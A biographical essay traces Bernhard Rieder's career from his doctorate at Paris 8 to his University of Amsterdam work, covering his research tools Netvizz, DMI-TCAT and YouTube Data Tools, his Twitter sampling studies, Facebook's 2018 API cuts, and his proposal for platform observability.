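# Bernhard Rieder: his career from Paris 8 to media studies at the University of Amsterdam

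## Studies in Vienna, and doctorate and first teaching post at Paris 8

Bernhard Rieder is a media scholar and self-taught programmer who studies how software sorts, ranks and filters what people see, and who also writes research software. He is Associate Professor of New Media and Digital Culture at the University of Amsterdam, where he works with the Digital Methods Initiative, a research group led by Richard Rogers. Researchers who use digital methods study society and culture through data and devices native to the internet, such as links, likes, hashtags and search rankings. Much of this material is on platforms, the large online services, such as Facebook and YouTube, on which others publish, trade or build software. Researchers can often collect it through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request a platform's data on terms the platform sets. Information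 retrieval is the technical field that deals with finding and ranking items in a collection of documents or data, and its best-known use is web search.

Rieder studied communication, history and philosophy at Vienna University, according to his University of Amsterdam profile, *Dr. B. (Bernhard) Rieder*. He had little formal technical training, but Rieder (2020), in *Engines of Order*, recalls that he began to program in high school and worked as a web developer during his university studies, spending much of his time on relational databases, which store information in linked tables. The sources give no exact dates for his studies in Vienna. Monoskop's *Bernhard Rieder*, a short undated profile, gives his year of birth as 1976, which makes a start before the mid-1990s unlikely. By June 2005 he was signing his work from the Département Hypermédia of Université Paris 8, in Saint-Denis, but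 his position there before his doctorate is unclear.

Rieder's doctorate was in information and communication sciences, a French discipline usually shortened to SIC. It combines information science, the study of documentation and how to find relevant material, with communication science, the study of the media and their social power. In *La question de la normativité des objets techniques* (2008), Rieder places the discipline halfway between the social sciences and engineering. This suited him, as he wanted both to write programs and to study their effects on public life.

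### Handing tasks to software

Delegation, the theme of Rieder's thesis, already appears in his paper *Agent Technology and the Delegation-Paradigm in a Networked Society*, which is undated but cites a 2002 book and so was written no earlier than that year. The paper looks at software agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves once someone has started them. Rieder points out that the technique was old. In 1963 Fernando Corbató wrote a program for the IBM 7094 that stayed in the computer's memory and backed up files unprompted, and he called it a daemon. The job had since changed from looking after the machine, as a daemon does, to mediating between the machine and a person.

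Rieder divides the work people hand over to agents into connecting, translating and filtering. Connecting covers searching, comparing prices, and deciding when something deserves the user's attention, which he calls the secretary function. Translating turns a question in ordinary language into a database query, or converts data from one file format to another. He developed filtering the most in his later work. One of his examples is Google's news service, which then monitored some 4,000 sources, grouped their articles by topic, and rated a topic as important if many articles covered it. Readers got a view of the news that no editor had put together. Rieder already asks in this paper whether programming is a political act, since it structures what other people perceive.

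### Search engines as "black foam"

Rieder (2005), in *Networked Control*, an article for the *International Review of Information Ethics*, put that question to search engines. He defines a search engine as software that indexes a defined set of data, has some technique for retrieving items from the index, and displays the results in a particular form. This gives four layers, with choices for the developer at each:

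- **Data:** what to cover (one site or the whole web) and what to extract from it.
- **Index:** how to structure it, how much of the data to include, how often to update.
- **Retrieval:** how a query relates to the index, what counts as relevant, how to order the results.
- **Representation:** whether to show a list, a map, a tree or something else.

Critics had often called search engines black boxes, meaning that outsiders can observe what goes in and what comes out but not the mechanism. Rieder's objection is that a box at least has an outline. The four layers are largely independent modules, and by 2005 other developers were attaching modules of their own. Touchgraph's GoogleBrowser redrew Google's results as an animated network, and several research projects re-sorted results before showing them to the user. People who tuned web pages to climb the rankings belonged to the process as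 well. With this many programs and people involved, nobody can say quite where the system starts or ends. Hence "black foam", a mass of opaque bubbles with no clear edge. (Rieder credits the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk with a recent use of the foam metaphor in a very different context.)

The image makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a search result depends on many programs and people, in Rieder's words, "there is power, but nobody has it." But he doesn't conclude that power is spread evenly. PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages by the links that point to them, treats a link as a vote for popularity. That is an assumption about how society works, and Google applied it to every page alike. A journalist can use many small cues to tell a company brochure from a United Nations communiqué, but a ranking formula uses only a few criteria, and businesses have the money to adapt their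 pages to them.

His remedy was a "symmetry of confidence". He argued that because the public has to trust search companies, the companies should have to return that trust by opening their indexes and server farms to search programs written by the public. He compared this to the duty of French television networks to invest part of their revenue in cinema. The companies could still sell advertising and even keep their own formulas secret. Google already gave outside programs access to its search, but with a limit of 1,000 requests a day, which he considered far too low for effective re-ranking.

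Rieder thought it would be very hard to decide which values a law requiring a fairer ranking formula should write into it, and he expected commercial sites to adapt quickly to any new formula. The second problem seems to apply to his own plan too, since a ranking method that volunteers write in the open is at least as easy to study and exploit as a secret one. He calls for criteria that would resist this but doesn't describe any. A better defence of his plan starts from his remark that choice may be the only answer where control is impossible. If people use many different rankings, sites gain less from gaming any one of them.

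### procspace and the encounter with information retrieval

Rieder was building one of these add-on modules himself, called procspace. A footnote in the 2005 article gives it as an example of software that processes search results further, using vector models to compare documents. So the system existed by June 2005, although the conference paper he later cites for it is dated 2008.

A vector model turns each document into a row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, which in the simplest version are just counts of how often the word occurs. Two documents are similar if their rows have similar proportions. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between the rows:

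$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Suppose the vocabulary is "search", "power" and "cinema". Document A has the counts (2, 1, 0), B has (4, 2, 0) and C has (0, 1, 3). A and B score 1, the maximum, because they use the words in the same proportions, even though B uses each word twice as often. A and C share only one word and score about 0.14. The program can therefore put A next to B using only word counts, without any information about what the words mean.

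An ordinary search engine compares documents with a query and lists them in order, best match first. A program that compares documents with each other can link each one to related texts, so a reader can move between them without typing a new query. Rieder writes that procspace generated such paths using "a variety of algorithmic methods", which he does not list, and that the aim was connection, enrichment and overview instead of the serial order that dominates search.

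Rieder describes encountering information retrieval during his doctorate as a "shock". He was comfortable writing code but had not realised how much he was missing. The field was established and had a large stock of well-documented methods, often more mathematical than he was used to but relatively simple to implement and open to endless variation. His main research interest became how such methods get mixed up with political, cultural and economic matters. He wrote this about fifteen years later, in a book about these methods, so he may have tidied the account somewhat in hindsight, but the footnote confirms that he was working with vector models before he finished his thesis.

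### The thesis of 2006

The title of the thesis translates as "Metatechnologies and delegation: for a society-oriented design in the era of Web 2.0". Web 2.0 was then the name for sites that depend on their users' contributions. The thesis's catalogue entry does not name the supervisor or jury, who remain undocumented.

Rieder (2006), in *Métatechnologies et délégation*, uses the concept of delegation to examine the relation between people and machines as one of power and control. A program's designer decides which tasks the machine takes over and which stay with people. For most programs, this choice hardly matters to anyone but the user, but it matters more for what he calls metatechnologies, which filter, structure, organise and merge flows of information and communication. He adapted the term from the writer Steven Johnson's "metaform", a name for media formats that sort or comment on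 other people's material and need not offer any of their own.

These programs can be compared with mass media because they take over part of an editor's work, even if they never produce any text. A newspaper chooses which events to cover and how much space to give each. The web's basic protocol has no search function, catalogue or archive, so a further layer has to put its contents in order, and metatechnologies do this automatically.

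Rieder then claims that such programs mix social theories with technical ones. PageRank, from the article of the year before, is an example. It combines a calculation on a network of links with the belief that a link expresses approval and that approval from many sites means importance. Without that belief, the calculation would still run, but there would be no reason to put its result at the top of the page.

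Rieder concludes that if software has cultural functions of this sort, the methods for developing it need to change, and he calls for a "critical technical practice". The term comes from Philip Agre, an AI researcher who turned to social theory, and means building technology while questioning the assumptions that go into it. Rieder calls the result "society-oriented design", in which developers should consider a program's effects on society as well as the needs of its users. These can conflict, as when a search ranking satisfies everyone who uses it but makes a publisher who never uses it hard to find.

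This last step looks like the hardest, because it requires giving developers a procedure for picking a better view of society, not just showing that a formula contains one. Two years later Rieder was still asking whether design methods could cope with social stakes that are large, ambivalent and difficult to formalise.

### Teaching at Paris 8, and two texts of 2008

After his doctorate, Rieder became an assistant professor in the Département Hypermédia at Paris 8. The University of Amsterdam gives no year for the appointment, so it can only be dated to 2006 or later. At Paris 8 he co-directed a master's programme, "Création et Edition Numériques" (digital creation and publishing), and belonged to the university's research laboratory, the Laboratoire Paragraphe. By his own account, he taught programming for about a decade in total, to students ranging from beginners to master's-level computer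 scientists, but he doesn't break those years down by institution. Monoskop lists him as assistant professor in Paris and Amsterdam at once, which suggests that the posts overlapped.

In January 2008 he returned to the image of foam in a talk at the technical university in Compiègne. In *Membranes numériques* (2008), Rieder applies the image to people, an idea he was developing with Mirko Tobias Schäfer of Utrecht University. Researchers usually described groups online as communities, networks or crowds, and he thought each of these terms missed something. A community needs a shared identity, which most users of a large site don't have. A network needs ties stable enough to trace. In a crowd, individuals merge into a mass, while people online were building profiles of themselves. Two strangers who label their photos with the same keyword have some contact, but too little to count as a relation.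 In a foam, each bubble is closed but shares its walls with others. Rieder treats the functions of a site (contact lists, tags, comments) as walls that both separate and connect people.

The article on the normativity of technical objects, from the same year, is the clearest worked example of what he meant by metatechnologies. It starts from Martin Heidegger, for whom modern technology as a whole was a way of seeing the world as a resource to exploit. Rieder keeps the idea that technology is never neutral but drops the idea that it has a single essence. In his view, there are only particular objects, each with its own values built in, and a critic has to look at them one at a time. He examines two websites that both selected and ranked news.

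Google News staff chose its sources by hand, about 4,500 for the English version and over 500 for the French. Software grouped the articles by subject and produced a new front page every fifteen minutes. The main known ranking factors were how many sources took up a story and how fast it spread among them. On Digg, anyone could submit a link, and some two million registered members could vote it up or bury it. Rieder describes the difference with two standard ideas from communication research, gatekeeping (who decides what gets in) and agenda-setting (who decides what gets prominence). Digg gave both roles to its members, while Google News left them largely with established news organisations, though it gave small outlets more visibility than they usually had.

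A very small group of Digg members turned out to have submitted a very large share of the stories that reached the site's front page. In autumn 2006 the developers changed the formula so that a story needed votes from members who were not close to each other in the site's social network. They treated a social problem, that a few members had too much influence, by rewriting an algorithm. This is a good case for Rieder because "diversity" here is both a political value and a ranking factor, and someone had to decide how to measure it.

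The article's evidence is weaker than its argument. Both companies kept their exact formulas secret, and Rieder says that researchers had to infer how the constantly changing sites worked from what appeared on screen. He relied on the companies' explanations, press and blog reports, and the visible behaviour of the two services. He called for critics to show as empirically as possible how such systems organise social life, but the article includes no systematically collected data from either site.

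## The move to Amsterdam and the tools built with the Digital Methods Initiative

Rieder joined the University of Amsterdam between 2006, when he received his doctorate, and September 2012. No source gives the year, and Monoskop's profile, which lists posts in both Paris and Amsterdam, is undated. He was there by 10 September 2012, when Anne Helmond, a media researcher at Amsterdam, called him "my colleague" in *Visualizing bipartite Facebook Like networks* (Helmond, 2012). The publication list in his University of Amsterdam profile starts in 2011, which makes a move by that year fairly likely, though staff can add older work to such lists. The list has six items for 2012, in English, French and German, including an essay on PageRank. An undated contributor note gives his title as associate professor and the address of his blog, The Politics of Systems.

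### The Digital Methods Initiative

The Digital Methods Initiative (DMI) began as a collaboration between the university's New Media and Digital Culture programme and the Govcom.org Foundation, which Richard Rogers also directs. The group works with what Rogers calls the "natively digital". Search engines already rank pages and platforms already count likes, so researchers can reuse those rankings and counts instead of adapting surveys or interviews to the web. The University of Amsterdam's profile of Rogers calls this "repurposing online devices".

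Much of the work happens at schools that the group holds every winter and summer. In *DMI Wiki Analytics Workshop report*, Helmond announced the fourth annual summer school in 2010, so the first probably took place in 2007. The 2010 school was open to advanced bachelor's students, master's students and doctoral candidates, among others. Participants form teams, use the group's tools to study a social or political question, and present their findings at the end. The schools give someone who writes research software a regular supply of users who can't program and who will quickly find whatever is confusing or broken.

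Rieder is usually called a "collaborator" at the DMI, though the University of Amsterdam's *Digital Methods Initiative* page lists him among the staff. He wrote and maintained tools, recorded tutorials and took bug reports. Other universities came to rely on the software, but Borra, Peeters and Rieder (2020) recall in *Starting up the project* that they had done such work for years "mostly in our spare time".

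### Netvizz

Netvizz was an application that ran inside Facebook and exported data for research. Its exact release date is undocumented, but it was running before September 2012, when Helmond described a feature that Rieder had just added. Rieder presented Netvizz to other researchers in *Studying Facebook via data extraction*, a paper for the ACM Web Science conference in Paris in May 2013.

After a user logged in and gave permission, Netvizz requested data from Facebook's API on the user's friends, a group or a page. It returned files in standard formats, including a network file that the user could open in Gephi, a free program for drawing and measuring networks. In a friendship network, each point is one of the user's friends, and a line joins any two who are friends with each other. Users would typically see separate clusters for school, family and work in their own networks.

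The 2012 feature added a second kind of point, for things people had liked. Lines in this "bipartite" network connect people only to things they liked, so two of a user's friends who have never met can appear close together because they like the same bands. In his paper, Rieder distinguishes demographic, relational and "post-demographic" analysis. Rogers had used the last term for profiling people by their tastes and interests rather than by census categories such as age or income.

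The paper also discusses the ethics of this data collection, which Rieder calls difficult. One problem with the design is that the user who clicks the button consents, but the friends in the file may not know it exists. Rieder cites Michael Zimmer's critique of an earlier dataset of Facebook profiles, which came from students at a supposedly anonymous university that outsiders had identified.

Pages, which could be enormous, raised fewer problems of this kind because anyone could read them. In *Data critique and analytical opportunities for very large Facebook Pages*, Rieder and colleagues (2015) used the API to study "We are all Khaled Said", the Egyptian page named after a young man whom police killed in 2010. The team included journalism scholars in Cairo and Middle East scholars in Amsterdam, who could interpret the data. Rieder later had to close Netvizz when Facebook restricted its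 API.

### DMI-TCAT, with an example by hand

Rieder and his Amsterdam colleague Erik Borra built the Digital Methods Initiative Twitter Capture and Analysis Toolset (DMI-TCAT) and were collecting tweets with it by January 2013. Its code repository dates from 10 April 2013, according to the *Digital Methods Initiative* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, but the university says the two released it as open source in 2014. The dates are compatible because a repository can stay private for months.

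An institution installs TCAT on its own server. ETHOS Lab, which runs a copy at the IT University of Copenhagen, explains that a researcher begins with a "query bin", a named list of hashtags or other terms to track. TCAT then keeps a connection open to Twitter's Streaming API, and Twitter sends each matching tweet within seconds of its posting. Someone who sets up a bin halfway through a protest therefore has to find the earlier tweets elsewhere. The researcher can narrow the stored tweets by date or keyword and export the selection. The Social Media Observatory, a German research service, says the main outputs are CSV files, which open in a spreadsheet, and GEXF files, which contain networks.

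One of the standard networks shows which hashtags people use together. Suppose a bin contains four tweets with these hashtags:

1. #climate #flood
2. #climate #flood #insurance
3. #climate #energy
4. #flood #insurance

Every pair of hashtags within a tweet counts once. The first tweet has one pair, the second has three, and the third and fourth have one each, six in total. Adding up the repeats gives the weight of each line, or "edge", in the network:

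| Pair | Found in tweets | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| #climate – #flood | 1, 2 | 2 |
| #flood – #insurance | 2, 4 | 2 |
| #climate – #insurance | 2 | 1 |
| #climate – #energy | 3 | 1 |

In Gephi, #climate, #flood and #insurance would form a triangle, with #energy linked only to #climate. With a hundred thousand tweets, the same procedure maps the topics within a debate, and a researcher can look for hashtags that connect two otherwise separate clusters.

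Under this counting rule, a tweet with $k$ different hashtags adds $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so a tweet with two adds one pair and a tweet with ten adds 45. People who use many hashtags therefore influence the map far more than people who use few. The weight of 2 between #flood and #insurance could also come from one person tweeting twice. The network file wouldn't show this, so the researcher has to go back to the tweets.

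### YouTube Data Tools

Rieder wrote YouTube Data Tools by himself. The citation he asks users to include has the year 2015, for version 1.31, but there is no documented date for the first release. It runs on a web page, so most users install nothing. Aarhus University's *YouTube Data Tools* guide describes six modules, all of which send requests to YouTube's API:

- **Channel info** and **channel list** return basic facts and statistics on one channel or on the channels that match a search.
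- **Video list** does the same for the videos in a channel, a playlist, a search result or a list of IDs.
- **Video comments** downloads the comments under a video, with some analysis of them.
- **Channel network** starts from a few "seed" channels and follows the links to the channels they feature or subscribe to.
- **Video network** starts from a search or a list of videos and follows YouTube's "related videos".

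The lists and comments come as spreadsheet files and the networks as GDF files for Gephi. One network module maps the channels that channel owners choose to feature, so its links are a kind of endorsement. The other maps related videos, which YouTube's software chose. A cluster of these videos is evidence of how the platform groups its material, but it doesn't show whether any viewer moved from one video to the next.

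Rieder explains in *YouTube Data Tools* that people who install their own copy can also run two of the modules on a schedule. They can repeat the same search every day and save the order of the results to see how a ranking changes, even though the formula behind it stays secret. This provides some of the systematic evidence that Rieder called for but lacked in his 2008 article on Google News and Digg.

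It is unclear how many people used these tools. The makers call them "heavily used" on the *About* page of CAT4SMR, a later project to maintain them, but give no figure. By November 2024, 367 people had starred TCAT's code on GitHub, and users had made 114 copies of it. Those numbers mostly reflect interest among programmers, though the tools were meant for people who don't program.

### What a tool lets researchers see

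In *Programmed method* (2014), Borra and Rieder wanted to do more than describe TCAT technically. They argue that the type of data a system collects and the methods its makers build into it affect what kind of knowledge it can produce. For example, someone has to decide whether an edge in a network graph counts tweets or people, and every later user inherits that decision. They conclude that toolmakers should work out the method and the design together.

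Borra and Rieder designed TCAT to avoid committing the user to a single approach. It stays close to the way Twitter structures information, supports several ways of sampling, and exports to other programs. A researcher can move from an overview of the whole collection to a group of users and then to a single tweet. Borra and Rieder call this "epistemic plurality" and hoped it would suit scholars from different disciplines. It widens the choice of method, but all the methods still work on what Twitter recorded, so they miss people who read tweets every day but never post.

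Rieder and Theo Röhle, a German media scholar, had already listed the risks of such work in a 2012 chapter, *Digital methods: five challenges*. The first is the lure of objectivity. Results can seem neutral because a computer produced them, although people chose the data and categories. The second is the persuasive power of images. In a Gephi map, for example, the distance between two hashtags depends partly on the layout method and its settings, but readers easily mistake it for a measurement.

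Black-boxing, the third, is the hardest for toolmakers to fix. Publishing the code helps only those who can read it, and even they may not know the statistical ideas behind it. Rieder and Röhle also warn that computational projects, which need programmers and money, can change what humanities departments value and fund. Finally, they warn against universalism, the temptation to treat one successful framework, such as network analysis, as an explanation of everything. They later argued for a broad education in the concepts that software contains, which they called *Bildung*. This seems right for Gephi or TCAT, but it is a heavy demand on people who chose these tools because they needed no programming.

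### EMAPS and the Utrecht fellowships

Rieder also took part in EMAPS, an EU-funded project on the uses of electronic mapping under Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science. Latour had earlier included tools by Rogers and colleagues in the exhibition "Making Things Public". The university gives no dates for Rieder's participation. The only firm date is 2014, when the project's online atlas, *Climaps: A Global Issue Atlas of Climate Change Adaptation*, appeared. Adaptation means coping with the effects of a warmer climate, as opposed to cutting emissions. The atlas has ten authors, including Borra, Rieder and Rogers, and the entry doesn't separate their contributions.

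He was also a visiting fellow at two Utrecht University institutes, the Centre for the Humanities and the Descartes Centre, which specialises in the history and philosophy of science. These stays are undated too. His work with Mirko Tobias Schäfer of Utrecht doesn't narrow the possible dates much, since it began in 2008 or earlier.

### One percent of Twitter

Rieder and Carolin Gerlitz, another media researcher, used TCAT to study a basic problem, how to choose which tweets to collect. Most studies of Twitter collected tweets by hashtag, by following connections outward from a list of accounts, or by features such as language or location. In *Mining one percent of Twitter*, Gerlitz and Rieder (2013) point out that each method assumes something about how people use the site. Collecting by hashtag, for instance, assumes that a conversation has a hashtag and that the researcher picked the right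 one. Researchers also can't tell from such a collection how large or unusual it is compared with the rest of Twitter.

They proposed a random sample as a baseline. Twitter's Streaming API offered one percent of all public tweets for free, and at the estimated 450 million tweets a day this came to about 4.5 million. For a percentage calculated from a random sample of $n$ tweets, the largest margin of error at 99% confidence is

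$$2.576\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

With 4.5 million tweets, the margin is about 0.06 percentage points. For a subgroup of 10,000 tweets, it would be about 1.3 points.

All this depends on the sample being random. danah boyd and Kate Crawford had questioned whether it was, since Twitter might be supplying only the first few thousand tweets of each hour, or tweets from one part of the network. Gerlitz and Rieder found that tweets arrived about two seconds after posting, which ruled out the first possibility. They then looked at automated accounts with a known output. One of them, SportsAB, tried to post 757 tweets every three hours. A one percent sample should catch seven or eight of these, and they caught between five and eight each time the account posted its full batch. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from very few accounts, and they asked for more testing. In 2014, Morstatter, Pfeffer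 and Liu compared the sample with the full stream and also found it representative.

The trial collection ran for 24 hours from the evening of 23 January 2013 and brought in 4,376,230 tweets from 3,370,796 accounts. Only 22.6% of the tweets came from Twitter's own website. The rest came from phones, other companies' programs and automated services, which raised the question whether all tweets were the same kind of thing.

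### Unequal tweets

For *Tweets Are Not Created Equal* (2018), Gerlitz and Rieder collected a full week of Twitter's one percent sample in June 2014, 31,707,162 tweets in all. Each tweet had a "source" field naming the program that sent it, and they found 75,096 different sources. Twitter let developers register a program under almost any name without review, so some of the names were random strings of letters. Twitter's iPhone and Android apps together accounted for just over half of the tweets.

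They calculated how often the tweets from each source contained Twitter's standard elements. The table gives a selection, in percent:

| Element | All tweets | iPhone app | Android app | Instagram | dlvr.it | Tribez |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | 15.9 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 39.1 | 27.6 | 100.0 |
| Mentions | 58.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Links | 16.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 100.0 |
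| Retweets | 33.0 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Replies | 18.3 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

People on phones mostly talk to each other. Dlvr.it posts links automatically, and Tribez is a series of games that tweeted whenever a player reached a goal. Instagram users wrote for Instagram, where hashtags were one of the few ways to be found, and then copied their posts to Twitter.

Gerlitz and Rieder treated each source's figures as a vector and compared sources by the cosine between their vectors, as the vector model does with documents. On the figures above, the iPhone and Android apps score almost exactly 1, while the iPhone app and dlvr.it score about 0.17. A network drawn from these scores separated everyday apps from professional and automated ones, though not very sharply. Gerlitz and Rieder called the method "clearly underdeveloped". They avoided sorting accounts into humans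 and bots. A person who writes a post and schedules it for later is using some automation, and many of the sources fell between the extremes.

The differences matter most in small collections. Dlvr.it sent 0.81% of all tweets but 11.8% of those with the hashtag #love, and many of its links led to unrelated advertising. A researcher who counted #love as a sign of public feeling would have counted a lot of spam. The source field could also help with interpretation. Gerlitz and Rieder cite David Robinson's analysis of Donald Trump's account. Robinson found that the tweets from an Android phone were angrier than those from an iPhone, and inferred that Trump wrote the Android tweets and his staff wrote the iPhone ones.

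Their conclusion is awkward for digital methods, which start from the units a platform supplies. Likes, hashtags and tweets are easy to add up because the platform gives them all the same form, but this makes it hard to see how differently people and programs produce them. On Twitter, the source field showed some of these differences. Gerlitz and Rieder knew of no equivalent on other platforms, so users of Netvizz and YouTube Data Tools had no similar way to check their counts.

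## Lost access to Facebook data, policy advice and Engines of Order, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 researchers who used Netvizz began to lose access to Facebook data. On 17 March *The Guardian* published Carole Cadwalladr's investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook data on up to 87 million people. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had gathered the data with a personality test that ran as a Facebook app. Until 2015 Facebook let apps read data on their users' friends too, so most of the 87 million had never taken the test.

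Bruns, in *After the ‘APIcalypse’*, dates the sharpest cuts to 4 April 2018, when Facebook reduced what its APIs returned on events, groups and pages, without warning, and closed Instagram's public API almost four months ahead of schedule. It also began to review existing apps. Posts on public pages had once been easy to collect, but by 2021 outside software could get only top-level metadata about a page, according to The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021). As *Apps and Their Affordances for Data Investigations* explains, Facebook also stopped allowing apps whose main purpose was to collect data, and Netvizz had no other purpose.

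Rieder applied for approval anyway but failed to get it, and Facebook gave no clear reason. He told the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers on 11 August 2018, in a message that Wellman (2018) forwarded in *Air-L Digest, Vol 169, Issue 16 (fwd)*. In a blog post that Bruns quotes, Rieder complained of a "structurally opaque and unhelpful environment" and announced that he would step back from Netvizz. He expected Facebook to steer academic research into new arrangements that it could control more tightly than an API.

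Netvizz's last day is undocumented, but the app stopped working no earlier than August 2018. Rieder wrote that month that it still worked and might go on living "a zombie existence", while The Conversation's *Facebook risks starting a war on knowledge*, also from August, called it banned and shut down. Both accounts could be right if Facebook had refused approval but not yet cut the app off. By that August, more than 300 academic works had cited Netvizz.

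### The privacy case

Archibong (2018) defended the changes for Facebook in *Facebook Platform Changes in Development*, telling developers that the company would review their conduct for evidence of misuse so that people could keep trusting it with their information. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for giving developers access to data about users' friends and failing to review developers and their apps properly.

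Netvizz had used the same kind of access for its friendship networks. In *Engines of Order*, Rieder mentions one "mildly insidious" result, in which researchers used Netvizz to find out which students were friends and then seated them apart in exams to prevent cheating. He blamed the 2018 restrictions on the unfettered access that Facebook had given anyone until 2015.

But Facebook had ended access to friends' data three years before the scandal, and the cuts of 2018 mostly affected public material. For example, research on British parties' Facebook campaigns would become much harder without Netvizz, according to The Conversation. *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, an open letter by researchers published in Internet Policy Review, adds that their field had issued its own ethics guidelines since 2002. The privacy case for restricting access is strong for friendship networks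 but weak for a party's posts to voters. Comments under those posts are harder to judge, because ordinary people write them, often without expecting anyone to collect them.

### Seven searches on YouTube

YouTube's API was much more open. In *From ranking algorithms to ‘ranking cultures’* (2018), Rieder, Matamoros-Fernández and Coromina used it to follow search results on seven controversial subjects from 9 June to 22 July 2016. YouTube Data Tools ran the same searches at the same time on each of the 44 days and saved the top 300 results, and they analysed the top 20. They presented an early version, *Visibility matters*, in London in September 2016.

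They measured change with a formula called rank-biased distance, which compares one day's list with the next:

$$d = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1} A_k$$

Here $A_k$ is the share of the top $k$ videos that both lists have in common. The result is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The parameter $p$ sets how much the top of the list counts. At their setting of 0.8, the first five places account for 86% of the measure. Swapping only the first two videos gives a distance of 0.2, while swapping only the tenth and eleventh gives about 0.003. This fits how people use search results, since most never look far down.

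| Search | Average daily change | Different videos | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| islam australia | 0.02 | 496 | Stable |
| gamergate | 0.03 | 483 | Stable |
| refugees | 0.31 | 969 | Stable, with "newsy" interruptions |
| syria | 0.47 | 1,068 | Stable, with "newsy" interruptions |
| islam | 0.71 | 1,317 | Stable, with "newsy" interruptions |
| sanders | 0.74 | 1,152 | "Newsy" throughout |
| trump | 0.80 | 1,777 | "Newsy" throughout |

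Gamergate was a conflict over the harassment of women in the games industry, which its supporters presented as a campaign for ethical journalism. The article says the video counts cover the top 20, but 44 lists of 20 can hold at most 880 videos, so the counts probably cover all 300 results. The patterns also depend partly on judgement. The averages for "islam" and "sanders" are almost the same, but Rieder and his co-authors separated them after looking at the charts, which showed several popular videos repeatedly returning for "islam".

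View counts explained little of the ranking. The most viewed video for "gamergate" showed Anita Sarkeesian, a critic of sexism in games, on Stephen Colbert's talk show, but never rose above 14th place. YouTube personalities who sided with Gamergate took the top places. Under "syria", channels with barely edited footage of weapons in action often outranked news organisations, despite having fewer views. Rieder and colleagues conclude that YouTube favoured a new elite of channels that relied on controversy and had loyal subscribers. Some of their owners knew how to take advantage of sudden public interest. After the Orlando nightclub shooting of 12 June, one YouTuber tagged a video about fear of Islam with the words "Orlando shooting", and it reached third place for "islam".

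The explanation for the timing of the changes is less convincing. Over ten days around the shooting, the "islam" ranking tended to change more on days when people published many new videos, with a correlation of 0.756. For "refugees", over six days around World Refugee Day, the same correlation was negative, but it rose to 0.947 when the researchers shifted the ranking data by a day. They had plausible reasons for the shift, including time zones, but they made it after seeing the first result, and six days is very little data.

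The API also left out personalisation and watch time, which YouTube had named as a ranking factor. Rieder and his co-authors didn't think the source code would be enough to explain the rankings, since these also depended on what viewers watched and what creators uploaded. They called this whole process a "ranking culture". In *Comparing Platform "Ranking Cultures" Across Languages*, Moe (2019) applied the idea to searches about Islam in Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. Padilla, Coromina and Prado later tracked four searches for 60 days. Public media made up only 3.7% of the channels they found, although YouTube selected a higher proportion of public media videos than of videos from other sources.

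### From transparency to observability

Rieder also began to advise on policy. In 2018 he was nominated as an expert to the European Commission's Observatory on the Online Platform Economy. Jeanette Hofmann, of the Berlin Social Science Center, was also a member. Rieder's individual contributions to the group are undocumented, but he and Hofmann write in *Towards platform observability* (2020) that its discussions partly inspired their proposal.

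Lawmakers mostly demanded transparency at the time. Germany's State Media Treaty, for example, required platforms to disclose their criteria for ranking and recommendation in an easily accessible form. Rieder and Hofmann treat transparency as a state that either exists or doesn't, while observability concerns the conditions for observing: who can look, what data they get, for how long, and whether they have the skills to understand what they see.

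Publishing a system's criteria may not help, as a spam filter shows. Users mark emails as spam or not spam, and the program learns from this how strongly each word indicates one or the other. Every word in a new email then affects the decision a little, so there is no short rule to disclose. YouTube's recommendations are even harder to explain. One model picks hundreds of candidates from the whole collection, another ranks them, and both learn from what users do. A correct description of the system could be out of date within two months, and even the company doesn't fully know what is happening on its platform.

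The proposal has three principles. Regulators should look beyond bias in particular algorithms and judge platforms by the public interest, which includes Airbnb's effect on cities and Uber's on transport. They should observe platforms continuously, because occasional audits miss too much. They should also pay for the skills this takes, at universities, newspapers and civil society groups as well as in their own offices. Rieder and Hofmann admit that "public interest" is vague, but see this as partly an advantage because platforms differ so much.

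They consider four sources of data for continuous observation. First, platforms can sign agreements with researchers, as Facebook did with Social Science One, a scheme for studying its influence on elections. The scheme suffered delays and restrictions, and Facebook kept control of the terms. Second, platforms can build interfaces for public scrutiny, like Facebook's library of political advertisements. The best model may be German petrol stations, which have to report their prices to the competition authority in real time so that apps can display them. The third source is developer APIs, though companies can restrict them at will, as Rieder knew from Netvizz. The fourth is scraping, in which software copies what appears on the user's screen. Before the 2017 German election, 4,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded their Google results for parties and candidates. Scraping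 captures personalised results, which APIs miss, but companies can block it or threaten to sue. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were collecting political advertisements this way.

Rieder and Hofmann concede that all four routes raise serious privacy concerns, and that in some cases the right balance may mean more restrictions. Among other things, they suggest letting researchers run limited code on a platform's servers, so that the data never leaves. This would directly address the worry behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, since Kogan had passed on data he had copied off the platform. But researchers would then depend on the platform's machines, and would need a way to check that the data there is complete.

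They mainly demand a legal right to data, because companies can withdraw anything they offer voluntarily. They propose a European Platform Observatory with its own funding and a public-interest mandate. In 2005, Rieder had wanted search companies to open their indexes to programs written by the public. Fifteen years later, after a data scandal, he wanted public institutions to help decide who gets access. *Outside the Black Box* has since applied the idea to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and finds new observability rules there alongside the familiar duties to explain algorithms.

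### Engines of Order

Rieder's book *Engines of Order* came out on 11 June 2020, and the Dutch Research Council paid to make it free to read. The last of its historical chapters reworks "What Is in PageRank?", his 2012 essay for the journal *Computational Culture*. Another grew out of a 2017 article on the Bayes classifier, and the opening chapter reuses passages from articles of 2016 and 2017. The book's subject goes back to procspace and his thesis.

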